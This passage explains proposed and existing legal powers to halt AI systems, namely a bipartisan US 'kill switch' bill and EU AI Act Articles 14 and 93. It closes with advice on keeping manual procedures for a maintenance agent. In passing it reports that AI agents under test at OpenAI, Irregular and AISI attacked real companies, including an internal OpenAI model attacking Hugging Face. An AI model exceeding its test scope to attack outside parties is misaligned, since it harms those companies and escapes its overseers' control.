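The bill might not have covered the incidents that prompted it. Its definition of a covered incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents at OpenAI, Irregular and AISI were all taking tests. A court might decide that an attack on a real company falls outside the test, but the draft does not settle this. The emergency power is also narrower than some descriptions of it. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) says the department could act against systems that "could cause catastrophic harm", but the draft allows an order only after the department finds that a covered incident has already occurred.

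Several AI safety groups support the bill. The Trump administration has argued more generally that heavy restrictions could make American AI companies less competitive. A smaller practical objection is that the 15-day reporting deadline would do little during an emergency, because OpenAI's agents needed only three days to attack Hugging Face.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can halt them safely with a stop button or a similar procedure. The EU has postponed this duty until December 2027 at the earliest. High-risk systems include those that companies use to screen job applicants or manage critical infrastructure, but an agent that restarts an ordinary web service would probably not count.

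Article 93 covers general-purpose models, the kind that most agents use. The Next Web reports that since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a provider to restrict such a model on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. The public doesn't know whether the Commission has used this power, because its AI Office publishes nothing about it.

Withdrawing a product from the market is different from stopping a running agent, and it may do nothing about a model that was never for sale. OpenAI has said that the model that drove the Hugging Face attack was internal and never on the market. The Next Web considers it unsettled whether even the Act's duty to report serious incidents applies.

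An order under either law could take away the maintenance agent's model at short notice. The nightly job would then fail at its first call to the model, so the engineer should keep written instructions for installing the updates and restarting the service by hand.
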